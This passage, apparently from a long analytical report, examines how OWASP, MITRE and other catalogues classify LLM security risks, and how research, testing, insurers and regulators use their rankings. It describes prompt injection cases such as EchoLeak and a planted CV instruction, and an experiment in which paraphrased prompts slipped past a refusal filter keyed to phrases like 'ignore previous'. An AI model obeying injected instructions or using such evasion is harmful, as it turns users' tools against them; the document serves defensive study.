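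Others would treat prompt injection as a route to the other entries. Shifat and colleagues say that it often serves as "the initiating condition for downstream impact". They found it in 18 advisories, of which six also involved the supply chain and five also involved information disclosure. It also overlapped frequently with excessive agency and improper output handling. On this view, ranking prompt injection against information disclosure means ranking a cause against one of its effects. A list of harms could drop the injection entry and mention injection under each harm it leads to, but it would then repeat much the same advice in half a dozen entries.

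Cisco's framework separates objectives (why someone attacks) from techniques (how), and lists direct prompt injection as one of four techniques for an objective called goal hijacking. But its objectives are often themselves means to something else. Hardly anyone hijacks an agent's goals just to hijack them; attackers want data, money or access. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that injection between agents, which they also classify as goal hijacking, can lead to data theft and higher privileges.

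A catalogue could also use the underlying cause, the missing boundary between instructions and other content, as its entry. OWASP comes close in its agentic list, where it writes that an agent "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacker-controlled content" (quoted by Fidelis Security). MITRE's definition of CWE-1427 is also close. Such an entry would stay the same whether the text arrived by email or in an image, and whatever the attacker's goal. It would exclude most jailbreaks, because those are failures of the model's safety training.

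Every application built on a current LLM has this weakness, so a tester could correctly include it in every report, and no developer could resolve the finding. It is therefore better to explain it in a catalogue's introduction than to rank it as an entry.

OWASP's choice to keep the entry therefore seems right for a list aimed at developers, mostly because of cases like the CV. But first place then means that injection is the most important method of attack, not that it does more damage than information disclosure, which it often leads to.

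### Lumping and splitting

In 2026, OWASP added four newer risks to existing entries rather than creating new ones for them. It put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and model files that are not what they are presented as under supply chain. It put fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour under data and model poisoning, and insecure code from AI assistants under improper output handling.

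In the ten invented incidents, prompt injection is the most common first cause because attacks through email, a web page, a support ticket and an image all count under one heading. If a catalogue gave each of those routes its own entry, each would have one incident, and supply chain and misinformation would tie for first place with two. A catalogue could also split supply chain into add-ons and packages. A category's rank means little unless the other categories are about as broad, and nobody has a good way to measure breadth.

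A practical test of whether a type of attack needs its own entry is whether developers would defend against it differently. Attacks through images partly meet this test. They need different detection, because a filter that reads text won't catch an instruction in a picture, but the work of limiting what the model can do afterwards is the same. That argues for a subdivision within the injection entry, so readers can count entries at whichever level suits them. MITRE's sub-techniques allow this, but OWASP's flat list of ten has no second level.

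Speakeasy's vendor guide, *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained*, says that the agentic list instead split the single category of excessive agency into four: goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. It says the split matters because each has "a different enforcement answer". Blocking dangerous code, for example, is a different job from noticing that an agent has drifted away from its task.

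Fidelis Security finds more repetition in the same list. It says four of the ten entries share one control, limiting what a single bad decision can affect, and three others share another, handling credentials. Both vendors can be right, since an entry can need its own defence as well as a shared one, but the overlap weakens the case for ranking the four pieces of excessive agency as separate risks.

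Splitting also makes the two OWASP lists hard to compare. Speakeasy describes goal hijack both as part of what used to be excessive agency and as "the agentic generalization of prompt injection", so it corresponds to two entries on the LLM list. An analyst mapping agentic incidents back to that list would have to decide which of the two entries EchoLeak belongs under, which again raises the question of whether prompt injection is a risk, a method of attack or a cause of other risks.

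### What mappings between catalogues lose

Publishers try to reduce this confusion with mappings, tables that pair the entries of one catalogue with those of another. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of web security, pairs each risk on OWASP's 2025 LLM list with a class of traditional web attack and, where possible, with CWE weaknesses. It matches prompt injection with "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks" and five weaknesses. CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, appears under both information disclosure and system prompt leakage. The survey lists no weakness for misinformation because it treats misinformation as a product of how models generate text, not a classical software flaw.

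They worked mainly from definitions. Shifat and colleagues labelled real advisories with OWASP categories, so they could count which CWE labels appeared with each category. The two sets of pairings differ a lot.

| OWASP category (2025) | Weaknesses matched by Singh and colleagues | Most frequent labels in the 100 advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Cross-site scripting, SQL injection, code injection, command injection, prompt injection | Command injection (5), cross-site scripting (4) |
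| Excessive agency | Missing authorisation, missing authentication | Command injection (8), operating-system command injection (5) |
| Improper output handling | Improper encoding of output, unsafe deserialisation | Command injection (4), operating-system command injection (3) |
| Supply chain | Code from an untrusted source, downloads without an integrity check | Operating-system command injection (9), missing authentication (6) |
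| Data and model poisoning | Unverified data, improperly checked signatures | Unsafe deserialisation (4) |

Only the prompt injection row really agrees, probably because Singh and colleagues asked which flaw should underlie each risk, whereas advisory writers record the bug that needs fixing. When an agent with too much power runs an attacker's command, the maintainer records it as command injection. Neither answer is wrong, but someone who searched for excessive agency by looking up missing authorisation would overlook most of the cases Shifat and colleagues found.

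Using a mapping in reverse, to convert CWE labels into OWASP categories, is riskier still. In the sample of 100, eleven advisories carried the general CWE label for command injection. Shifat and colleagues marked eight of them as excessive agency, five as prompt injection, five as supply chain and four as improper output handling, an average of two OWASP labels each. The table by Singh and colleagues matches that CWE label only with prompt injection. Anyone who used it for the conversion would count all eleven advisories as prompt injection, although two careful readers gave only five of them that label.

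The error is larger in the full set of 295 advisories, where the four older weaknesses that Singh and colleagues list under prompt injection appear 76 times. Many of those must be ordinary bugs, such as an SQL injection in a package that works with LLMs, which an attacker could exploit without causing a model to misinterpret its input. Singh and colleagues made the table to guide their literature search, so this isn't a fair criticism of their work, but it is a good reason not to base an incident count on the table.

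OWASP publishes larger mappings. It says its 2026 LLM list comes with pairings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework to keep up to date. The crosswalk is useful for finding out which safeguards apply to a risk. Converting incident counts from one list to another would also require knowing whether two paired entries mean the same thing, one contains the other, or they only overlap. Kiribuchi and colleagues' single injection category corresponds to several entries in NIST and in ATLAS, so ten incidents in that category can't be converted into definite counts for the NIST or ATLAS entries.

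Mappings also go out of date when a catalogue renumbers its entries. Singh and colleagues' paper came out a month after the 2026 list but uses the 2025 numbers, so a program that matched the paper's table to the 2026 list by number would get eight of the ten rows wrong.

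## Do rankings steer research and security testing?

Singh and colleagues used OWASP's list to choose search terms and decide which papers to include in their survey, so the list affected what they read. If this happens widely, a risk that OWASP ranks highly will attract more papers, tools and grants than it otherwise would. But voters may also rank a risk highly because researchers and vendors already work on it. Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that votes reflect practitioners' worries, which fits that view.

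Dates help distinguish these explanations. If rankings steer research and testing, work on a risk should increase after an edition moves it up the list, but if rankings reflect existing work, the increase should come first. Something else could also cause both to rise. For example, when companies give models more tools, papers about hijacked agents and votes for excessive agency will probably both increase.

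A fair test would compare topics that narrowly made the list with topics that narrowly missed it. In autumn 2024, system prompt leakage and vector and embedding weaknesses were added as new entries, while backdoor attacks and insecure design were considered but not added. If the list directs effort, papers and scanner tests on the two new entries should have grown faster afterwards than those on the other two topics, although the comparison is imperfect because backdoors overlap with the existing poisoning entry. The available evidence is less precise than this test would require.

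### Which came first?

Research on prompt injection began before OWASP published the first edition of its list in August 2023. Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on the subject by Perez and Ribeiro. The list may still have brought the subject to more people.

Research on agent hijacking also seems to have grown before the ranking changed much. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used an LLM to extract attacks from 932 papers published between early 2023 and early 2026. Attacks that hijack a system or its tools grew from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026. OWASP moved excessive agency from eighth to sixth in 2024, and to third only in August 2026. The 2024 move could have contributed a little to the growth in research, but the spread of agents is a simpler explanation for both the research and the ranking.

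Total publication counts are less helpful for judging whether rankings steer research. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts 376 publications on automated red teaming in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. The count jumped after OWASP's first edition but fell after its second. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier cause of the jump than the first edition, and databases may not have finished indexing the papers from 2025.

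### Papers and prizes by risk

Iyer and colleagues also counted how many papers mention each kind of attack. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Type of attack | Papers | Closest OWASP entry and its 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | Prompt injection (1), in part |
| Prompt injection through outside content | 192 | Prompt injection (1) |
| Information disclosure | 55 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) |
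| Service disruption | 49 | Unbounded consumption (10) |

The top of the table fits OWASP's order, but the rest doesn't. Information disclosure ranked eight places above unbounded consumption in the 2025 list, yet it has only six more papers. Service disruption also has more individual mentions of attacks than disclosure (134 against 101). Some of the papers date from when OWASP ranked denial of service fourth and disclosure sixth, which may explain part of this. Even so, researchers don't seem to divide their effort by rank.

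The counts are incomplete. The papers came from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes LLM testing tools and doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. When Iyer and colleagues checked it against an independent survey, it contained only eight of the 26 relevant papers. They also left out attacks on training, so their table has no row for poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found 65 papers on poisoning, about a third of the count for injection, but it used a different search, so the two counts can't show how much more attention injection gets.

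Research on supply chain risks and misinformation is harder to count. Singh and colleagues compared eleven earlier surveys, most of which cover prompt injection, while only about half cover either of the other two. But these are security surveys, and much of the research on misinformation goes under other names, such as hallucination and fact-checking.

Competitions don't focus only on injection either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Maloyan, 2026), draws on three. In one, participants tried to get past several layers of defence. In another, they tried to manipulate LLMs that judge other models' answers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, they searched for hidden triggers planted during training. These three contests were the ones that suited one thesis, so they show only that poisoning has had a prominent competition too.

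### Tests built from the list

OWASP's list most clearly influences how people organise their work. Shifat and colleagues sorted advisories by the list's categories. Fasha, Sowan and Abul Rub (2026), in *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications*, proposed a defence in which LLM agents look for and counter the ten risks.

In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote ten hostile prompts for each of the ten categories in the list's 2025 edition. They then asked five general Llama models and five versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, whether each prompt was safe.

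The smallest Llama Guard model scored highest, at 76%. A Llama Guard model of the same generation with eight times as many parameters scored 33%, and two general models scored zero. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small specialised models often do better than large general ones.

The test is too weak to support much of that. All 100 prompts were hostile, so a model that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. The models could also produce only ten tokens, and any answer without the word "unsafe" counted as "safe". The two models that scored zero may therefore have failed to reach a verdict within the limit. One model flagged all ten injection prompts and none of the ten on system prompt leakage. Shahin and Alsmadi call it "highly resilient" to injection, but the test measured only whether it recognised an attack when asked, not whether it would resist one during a task.

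The test uses OWASP's categories but not its ranking, and the first- and tenth-ranked risks each get ten prompts. It includes supply chain risk but misses a large part of it, because asking a model whether a prompt is safe can't reveal whether a developer has installed a tampered package.

### How testing tools label what they find

Each of Shahin and Alsmadi's prompts has an identifier such as LLM01_001, which combines an OWASP number with a serial number. Commercial and open-source tools use similar labels. Promptfoo, for example, lets users choose ready-made test sets by OWASP or ATLAS category. OWASP helps buyers and developers find such tools through a directory of security products, which now has a section on AI and agentic red teaming.

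An OWASP number is clear only with the edition's year beside it because, unlike an ATLAS number, it depends on rank. With either catalogue, the label a finding gets also depends on the testing tool's own sorting rules. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a scanner that looked for leaked secrets and leaked system prompts. An early version filed both under system prompt leakage. Fixing the error moved findings between categories without changing the total, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the error.

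The same scanner shows how a list can broaden testing. It had two components for testing LLMs that predated OWASP's list. Maiorano added four more based on OWASP's categories, which extended the tests to excessive agency and unbounded consumption. The list probably had less effect on testing for injection, which people were doing anyway, than on testing for lower-ranked risks.

### Which defence covers which category?

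Maiorano wanted to know what it means when a team says it has covered an OWASP category. He built four small mock LLM services. The first had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which rejected prompts that matched any of eight known patterns, such as "ignore previous". The third had only usage limits, including a cap on answer length and a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth combined the refusal filter and usage limits with a login check on the application's tools and a filter for passwords and personal data.

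The scanner attacked each application ten times with the same 17 prompts and requests. The table shows how many successful attacks it recorded per run. Some prompts count more than once because the scanner sent them to several parts of an application.

| Category (2025 number) | No defences | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
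| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits cannot recognise a prompt injection. They appear to deal with four of the five categories, including prompt injection, because the scanner sent its prompts too fast and the application rejected most of them. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the usage limits blocked none of them.

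The refusal filter's perfect score on injection also fell, to four of 20 prompts blocked (20%) in the larger set. Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write five paraphrases of each prompt, and the filter blocked five of the 100 injection paraphrases (5%). For system prompt leakage, it blocked two of the eight original prompts and none of the 40 paraphrases.

The filter looks for trigger words, and Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original ones, so some fall was almost certain. The instruction was still realistic, because an attacker would avoid them too. The samples are small, so the true rate behind the 20% could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

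Putting a real Gemini model behind the filter made no measurable difference. That result is weak evidence about Gemini's own safety training, because the test counted a refusal only if it contained a set phrase, and Gemini may have refused in other words. Maiorano also concludes that usage limits remain effective when prompts are paraphrased. They do still stop floods of requests, but they blocked no prompts before paraphrasing, so paraphrasing could not lower the number they blocked.

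The study is still a strong reason to doubt claims of coverage. A team could install one filter, pass the 17-prompt test for LLM01 and tell customers that it had dealt with prompt injection, even though the prompts in a slightly broader test would get past the filter four times in five. Sensitivity to wording is a common problem in LLM security research, and is among the flaws that *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports in over 20% of the papers it reviewed.

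Maiorano chose categories more for ease of testing than for rank. He picked risks that a mock application could expose, so he tested those ranked sixth, seventh and tenth in the 2025 list but left out supply chain, poisoning and improper output handling, which ranked third to fifth.

### What researchers would fund

A survey of research priorities gives a very different order from OWASP's. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Most worked in machine learning or computer science.

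Respondents rated two statements from 1 to 5 for each area they knew. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

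| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
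| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 36 | Defences against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| 41 | Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 65 | Robustness to small changes in input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

A month before the survey opened, OWASP had ranked prompt injection first for the second time, so these experts weren't copying its order. But only four of them rated defences against injection, and if one had scored each question a point higher, the area would have risen from 51st to joint 37th. The $10 billion threshold for severe harm also counts against the area, since a stolen mailbox causes far less damage than that.

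The respondents chose which areas to rate, and O'Brien and colleagues had recruited many of them for their important papers in those areas. They may therefore have favoured their own fields, much as OWASP's voters may favour the problems they are paid to solve. All the privacy topics had too few ratings to rank, so the survey has no ranking to compare with OWASP's second place for information disclosure.

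A research ranking should differ from a risk ranking even if everyone agrees about the risks. Suppose one risk costs $1 billion a year and a research programme would reduce it by 1%, while another costs $100 million a year and the same programme would halve it. The first is the bigger risk, but the programme would save $10 million a year on it and $50 million on the second. In the survey, supply chain integrity ties for seventh on importance alone but falls to 41st because the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

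SQL injection is a more extreme case because it ranks high as a weakness, yet developers mostly need to use the fix they already have. Researchers have more left to discover about prompt injection, but if David C is right about how current models work, another filter may be a poor use of money. A funder could reasonably prefer work on limiting the damage, or on a model with a real boundary between instructions and data.

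Grant figures are too coarse to show whether funders follow the rankings. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave $25 million for tests of LLM agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas. Neither figure separates out money for prompt injection.

### Old editions in new papers

OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list in the first 48 hours, but researchers take much longer to adopt a new edition. Singh and colleagues last updated their literature search in August 2026, the month the new list came out, but kept the 2025 categories. Maloyan's thesis, from October 2026, still uses the 2023 list to classify threats. It puts insecure plugins under LLM07 and model theft under LLM10, although OWASP had dropped both as separate entries almost two years earlier.

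These delays are understandable. A thesis takes years, and changing the categories near the end would mean redoing finished work. Maiorano's study was two months old when the 2026 edition changed the meaning of three of the study's five labels.

If the promotion of excessive agency to third place leads to more research, most of the papers will probably appear in 2027 or later because of this delay. A comparison of the few months before and after August 2026 will therefore show little change, whether or not the list steers research.

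### Testing to the list

Teams that test against the list overlook risks that aren't on it, and they may also tune their defences to the best-known prompts in each category, as with Maiorano's filter.

A shared list gives researchers the common names they need. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known jailbreaking method under 29 different names across 376 papers. But to compare products, testers also need the same prompts and the same definition of success. Shahin and Alsmadi's 100% for LLM01 is the share of attacks that a model recognised when asked, while Maiorano's 20% is the share that a filter blocked. Maiorano published his prompts partly so that vendors could run them, but vendors can also tune their products to any published set. Keeping some prompts secret and paraphrasing the rest would help prevent this.

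Existing benchmarks are in some ways narrower than OWASP's list. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks into 24 combinations of target and method and checked three major public benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Together these covered at most six combinations, and none tested service disruption. Researchers have made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens as normal, and OWASP has had an entry for that kind of attack since 2023. A benchmark designer who had worked through all ten OWASP entries would at least have noticed that service disruption was missing.

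## How buyers, insurers and regulators use the rankings

Buyers, insurers and regulators of AI systems can cite a risk catalogue as a reference, turn its entries into a checklist, or make them a condition of a contract or policy. Each successive use makes the catalogue more binding, but mostly doesn't give the order of its entries more weight. For example, a supplier that has to pass a test for every risk on OWASP's LLM list must pass the test for the tenth risk as well as the first.

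The order of the risks matters when someone considers only those at the top of a list. A buyer with time to ask about only the top five LLM risks would ask about improper output handling and skip excessive agency under the 2025 list, but do the reverse under the 2026 list.

OWASP's own cut-off after tenth place probably has the largest effect. If OWASP had ranked risks only by recorded incidents in 2026, prompt injection would have dropped off the list and any checklist copied from it. The choice between votes and incident counts therefore matters a good deal to buyers, even if few of them care whether prompt injection ranks first or fourth.

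### Questionnaires and checklists

Companies often send software suppliers a security questionnaire before signing a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes one for AI. It is based on the group's *AI Controls Matrix*, a spreadsheet of things an organisation should be able to show that it does. The first version had 243 of these "control objectives" in 18 domains and mapped them to other standards, including ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

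Version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 247 controls, 13 of them in its model security domain. The Alliance lists prompt injection, model poisoning and unauthorised access to models among the threats that domain addresses, but the order of the list isn't a ranking. The new version also comes with assessment, audit and mapping materials. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) describes these as at least as important as the extra controls.

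LatticeFlow, which sells AI evaluation tools, turned the 2025 edition of OWASP's list into a checklist of ten risks and 40 controls, with pass-or-fail tests. The company adjusted the controls to what vendors were doing so that buyers could enforce them, but this also bases the standard on common practice. No supplier could honestly pass a control that required it to stop every injection. The controls for prompt injection therefore have to require precautions, such as filtering input, but a supplier can take all the usual precautions and still be easy to attack.

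David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If he is right, "Do you prevent prompt injection?" is a bad question for a supplier questionnaire, because it makes careless suppliers, who will answer yes, look safer than careful ones, who have to answer no.

David C suggests that designers assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. A buyer could ask what the model can read, send, change and delete while it is handling a stranger's text, and whether the supplier logs failed tool calls. He expects attackers to need several tries to get an injection right, so those failures may be the first sign of an attack.

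A voluntary document can also become compulsory through a contract. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is for organisations that build or run AI systems. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but both apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow the code. An organisation that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" make sure the provider follows the code too. A buyer who writes the code into a contract removes the supplier's choice about whether to follow it. This wouldn't require the supplier to work through the entries in OWASP's list, because the code only cites the list as one of several relevant publications.

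### When the numbers on a questionnaire change

OWASP's rank-based numbers cause more trouble in purchasing than in research, because buyers keep suppliers' answers and reuse them. Suppose a supplier completed a questionnaire in 2025 that identified each risk only by number. If the buyer's software loads the new titles in 2026 and keeps the old answers, some answers may appear under the wrong risks.

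| Number | What the supplier answered in 2025 | What the answer seems to mean in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Yes, we check where our models and packages come from | Yes, we limit what the model can do |
| LLM06 | Yes, we limit what the model can do | Yes, we cap spending and usage |
| LLM10 | No, we have no cap on usage | No, we don't check the model's output |

Eight of the ten answers are now matched to the wrong risk. The buyer has no reason to notice if a supplier answered yes to everything, because the answers still show no gaps, but a supplier that admitted one gap will be asked about a different one.

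An old answer can be out of date even when the entry keeps its number, as LLM01 and LLM02 did. The 2026 prompt injection entry covers instructions hidden in images and audio, but a supplier may have answered yes in 2025 because it filtered text. This mistake is harder to catch than a changed number because everything on the form still matches. Buyers can avoid both problems by storing each answer with the edition and full wording of its question, and by asking again when OWASP changes what an entry covers.

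Contracts that last several years have a similar problem, because a supplier's promise to address "the OWASP Top 10" doesn't specify an edition. If the contract names the 2025 edition, the supplier's duties stay the same but can go out of date. If it refers to the current edition, OWASP's voters can change those duties, and a future edition could remove prompt injection from them altogether. A sensible compromise is to name an edition and agree to review that choice when the next one comes out.

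### What insurers say they cover

Insurers have to decide whether a loss involving AI falls under a policy, and many older policies don't mention AI. The industry calls this "silent" exposure. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks after the NotPetya malware of 2017, when companies claimed for damage under policies written without hacking in mind. Lloyd's of London then told its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyberattacks.

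Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats, mostly from the OWASP and MITRE catalogues, with 26 insurance items, using public evidence up to May 2026. The insurance items were 14 AI-specific products and add-ons, six older kinds of policy (such as cyber and crime insurance), and six exclusions or expected exclusions.

Three people independently gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes, with LLMs helping to find evidence:

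- **Affirmative:** the insurer's public material names the threat, or uses wording broad enough to include it.
- **Silent:** the product neither clearly covers the threat nor excludes it.
- **Excluded:** the wording rules the threat out.
- **No public position:** the product doesn't address the threat, or there is too little evidence to tell.

The coders found no public position for 68% of the combinations. In the remaining 461, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53%, were silent in 28% and excluded it in 20%. Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and did not examine the contracts, which might cover less.

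The matrix has two rows for prompt injection. Providers claim that five products cover prompt injection in general, while four products don't mention it and three exclude it. For indirect injection, they claim that five do, while three don't mention it and two exclude it. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo claim that their specialist AI policies cover both, and Munich Re claims the same for its performance guarantee.

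The table compares the number of items that have an affirmative code to OWASP's ranking at the time. It pairs each OWASP entry with the closest threat in the matrix.

| OWASP's 2025 rank | Category | Items that claim to cover it, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 5 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 8 |
| 3 | Supply chain | 4 |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | 8 |
| 5 | Improper output handling | 4 |
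| 6 | Excessive agency | 7 |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | 6 |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 6 |
| 9 | Misinformation (hallucination) | 8 |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | 0 |

The two orders are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Insurers evidently read the catalogues, but nothing here suggests that they use the ranks to decide what to cover.

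This isn't necessarily a mistake. Insurers pay for losses, so they tend to name things that can lose a customer money or get it sued. The most widely covered threats in the study, with nine items each, were intellectual property infringement and attempts to fool a model, such as one that checks customers' identities. Injection is usually a way of causing some other loss. If criminals had used EchoLeak, a victim could have described the theft to its insurer as indirect prompt injection or as disclosure of sensitive information, and more products claim to cover disclosure.

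### One loss, two descriptions

Exclusions, by contrast, are often defined by the cause of a loss. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. It removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Leung and colleagues counted only three of the 55 threats as clearly excluded but expect the exclusion to apply more widely in practice. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley rules out 39.

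A customer whose AI assistant leaks a client list might therefore have a policy that covers leaks but excludes anything caused by AI. Whether prompt injection counts as a cause or a harm usually makes little practical difference when people sort incidents, but it can determine whether the insurer pays a claim.

A narrower question for cyber insurance is whether an injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system. In EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email, which anyone may do, and Copilot had permission to read the files it searched. An insurer could argue that nobody had accessed anything without permission. The customer could reply that an outsider obtained files they had no right to see. The customer seems to have the better argument, but the outcome would depend on the policy's wording and the court.

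Leung and colleagues think most claims for prompt injection will stay with cyber insurance, at least for now, and that AI policies will pay for what cyber policies don't cover. They considered whether claims would move to AI policies because some AI insurers describe attacks as failures of the model's performance. Cyber insurers have absorbed new kinds of attack before, including ransomware.

### Why a rank can't set a premium

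Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, use the catalogues as evidence. Leung and colleagues cite the pricing of Armilla's product warranty as an example. AIUC ties its liability policy, which pays up to $50 million, to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This kind of audit is the closest the insurance market comes to requiring customers to satisfy a catalogue entry.

An underwriter needs to know how often a loss will happen, how large it will be and whether it will hit many customers at once, and a rank provides none of these. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 2% chance per year of a successful injection that costs $200,000. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, or $4 million. If the attacks are independent, it will rarely get more than 35 claims.

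Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same assistant, and that each year there is a 2% chance that one flaw lets attackers into every customer's systems. The average cost is still $4 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one. Prompt injection could have the same rank in both cases, but the second could bankrupt a small insurer.

Leung and colleagues consider this kind of shared failure the only genuinely new problem in AI insurance. They mainly discuss the failure of a model that many companies depend on, and they list it separately from prompt injection. EchoLeak suggests that the two can overlap, since this prompt injection flaw was in a single service that Microsoft ran for all its customers.

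Few real figures exist for such a calculation. None of the AI insurers in the study publishes detailed loss data, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling these policies for less than two years. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues matched their threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still be common, because a gradual decline in a model's performance rarely makes the news.

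Insurers could learn more from asking how a customer has set up its system than from the rankings. Leung and colleagues listed Willison's combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out as a separate threat, and found no insurance product that clearly covered or excluded it. They recommend that underwriters check for the combination before offering cover, since removing any one of the three would block this kind of data theft. The check seems a better basis for a premium than any industry-wide rank, because the result differs between customers and a customer can change it.

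The catalogues also change faster than insurance policies. OWASP published a draft list of risks for agents' add-on skills in March 2026, and by May none of the insurers in the study had updated its wording to match. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes AI cover as inconsistent between insurers and calls on industry bodies, such as the Lloyd's Market Association, to publish model wording. That wording should avoid OWASP's numbers, for the same reason that buyers should.

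### Which official texts name prompt injection

The EU's AI Act is the strongest legal text in this area, but its cybersecurity article, *Article 15*, doesn't mention prompt injection. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection is probably missing because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before the term was coined in 2022.

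The omission may not matter much legally, because the article also requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A stranger who plants instructions in a CV fits that description well, and the Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Whether the requirement covers direct injection is less clear, because the attacker may be an authorised user. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's cybersecurity and robustness provisions and want technical standards to connect its legal terms with those of machine learning research.

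The start date for these duties has also been in dispute. AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) reported that on 28 April negotiators failed to agree on a proposal to postpone them. The proposal would have delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

Official guidance is more explicit about prompt injection but less binding.

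| Text | Does it name prompt injection? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, though its wording covers at least some cases | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | Yes, indirect injection, in the introduction | No |
| European standard EN 304 223, December 2025 | Yes, indirect injection, as a risk it addresses | Not by itself |
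| David C's post for the NCSC, December 2025 | Yes, it is the whole subject | No |
| Joint guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Yes, as a risk that agents inherit from LLMs | No |

DSIT gives indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own code. Yet the code's clause on threat modelling lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks to consider, and omits prompt injection. Model inversion and membership inference extract information about the training data, but few companies that deploy an office assistant should worry about them before they worry about prompt injection through the email it reads. Other clauses help against injection without naming it. For example, the code requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs, which limits what a successful injection can do.

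EN 304 223 is a standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. The Estonian standards body's page for it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it, so a company probably can't show compliance with the AI Act just by following the standard. Buyers can still require it in contracts.

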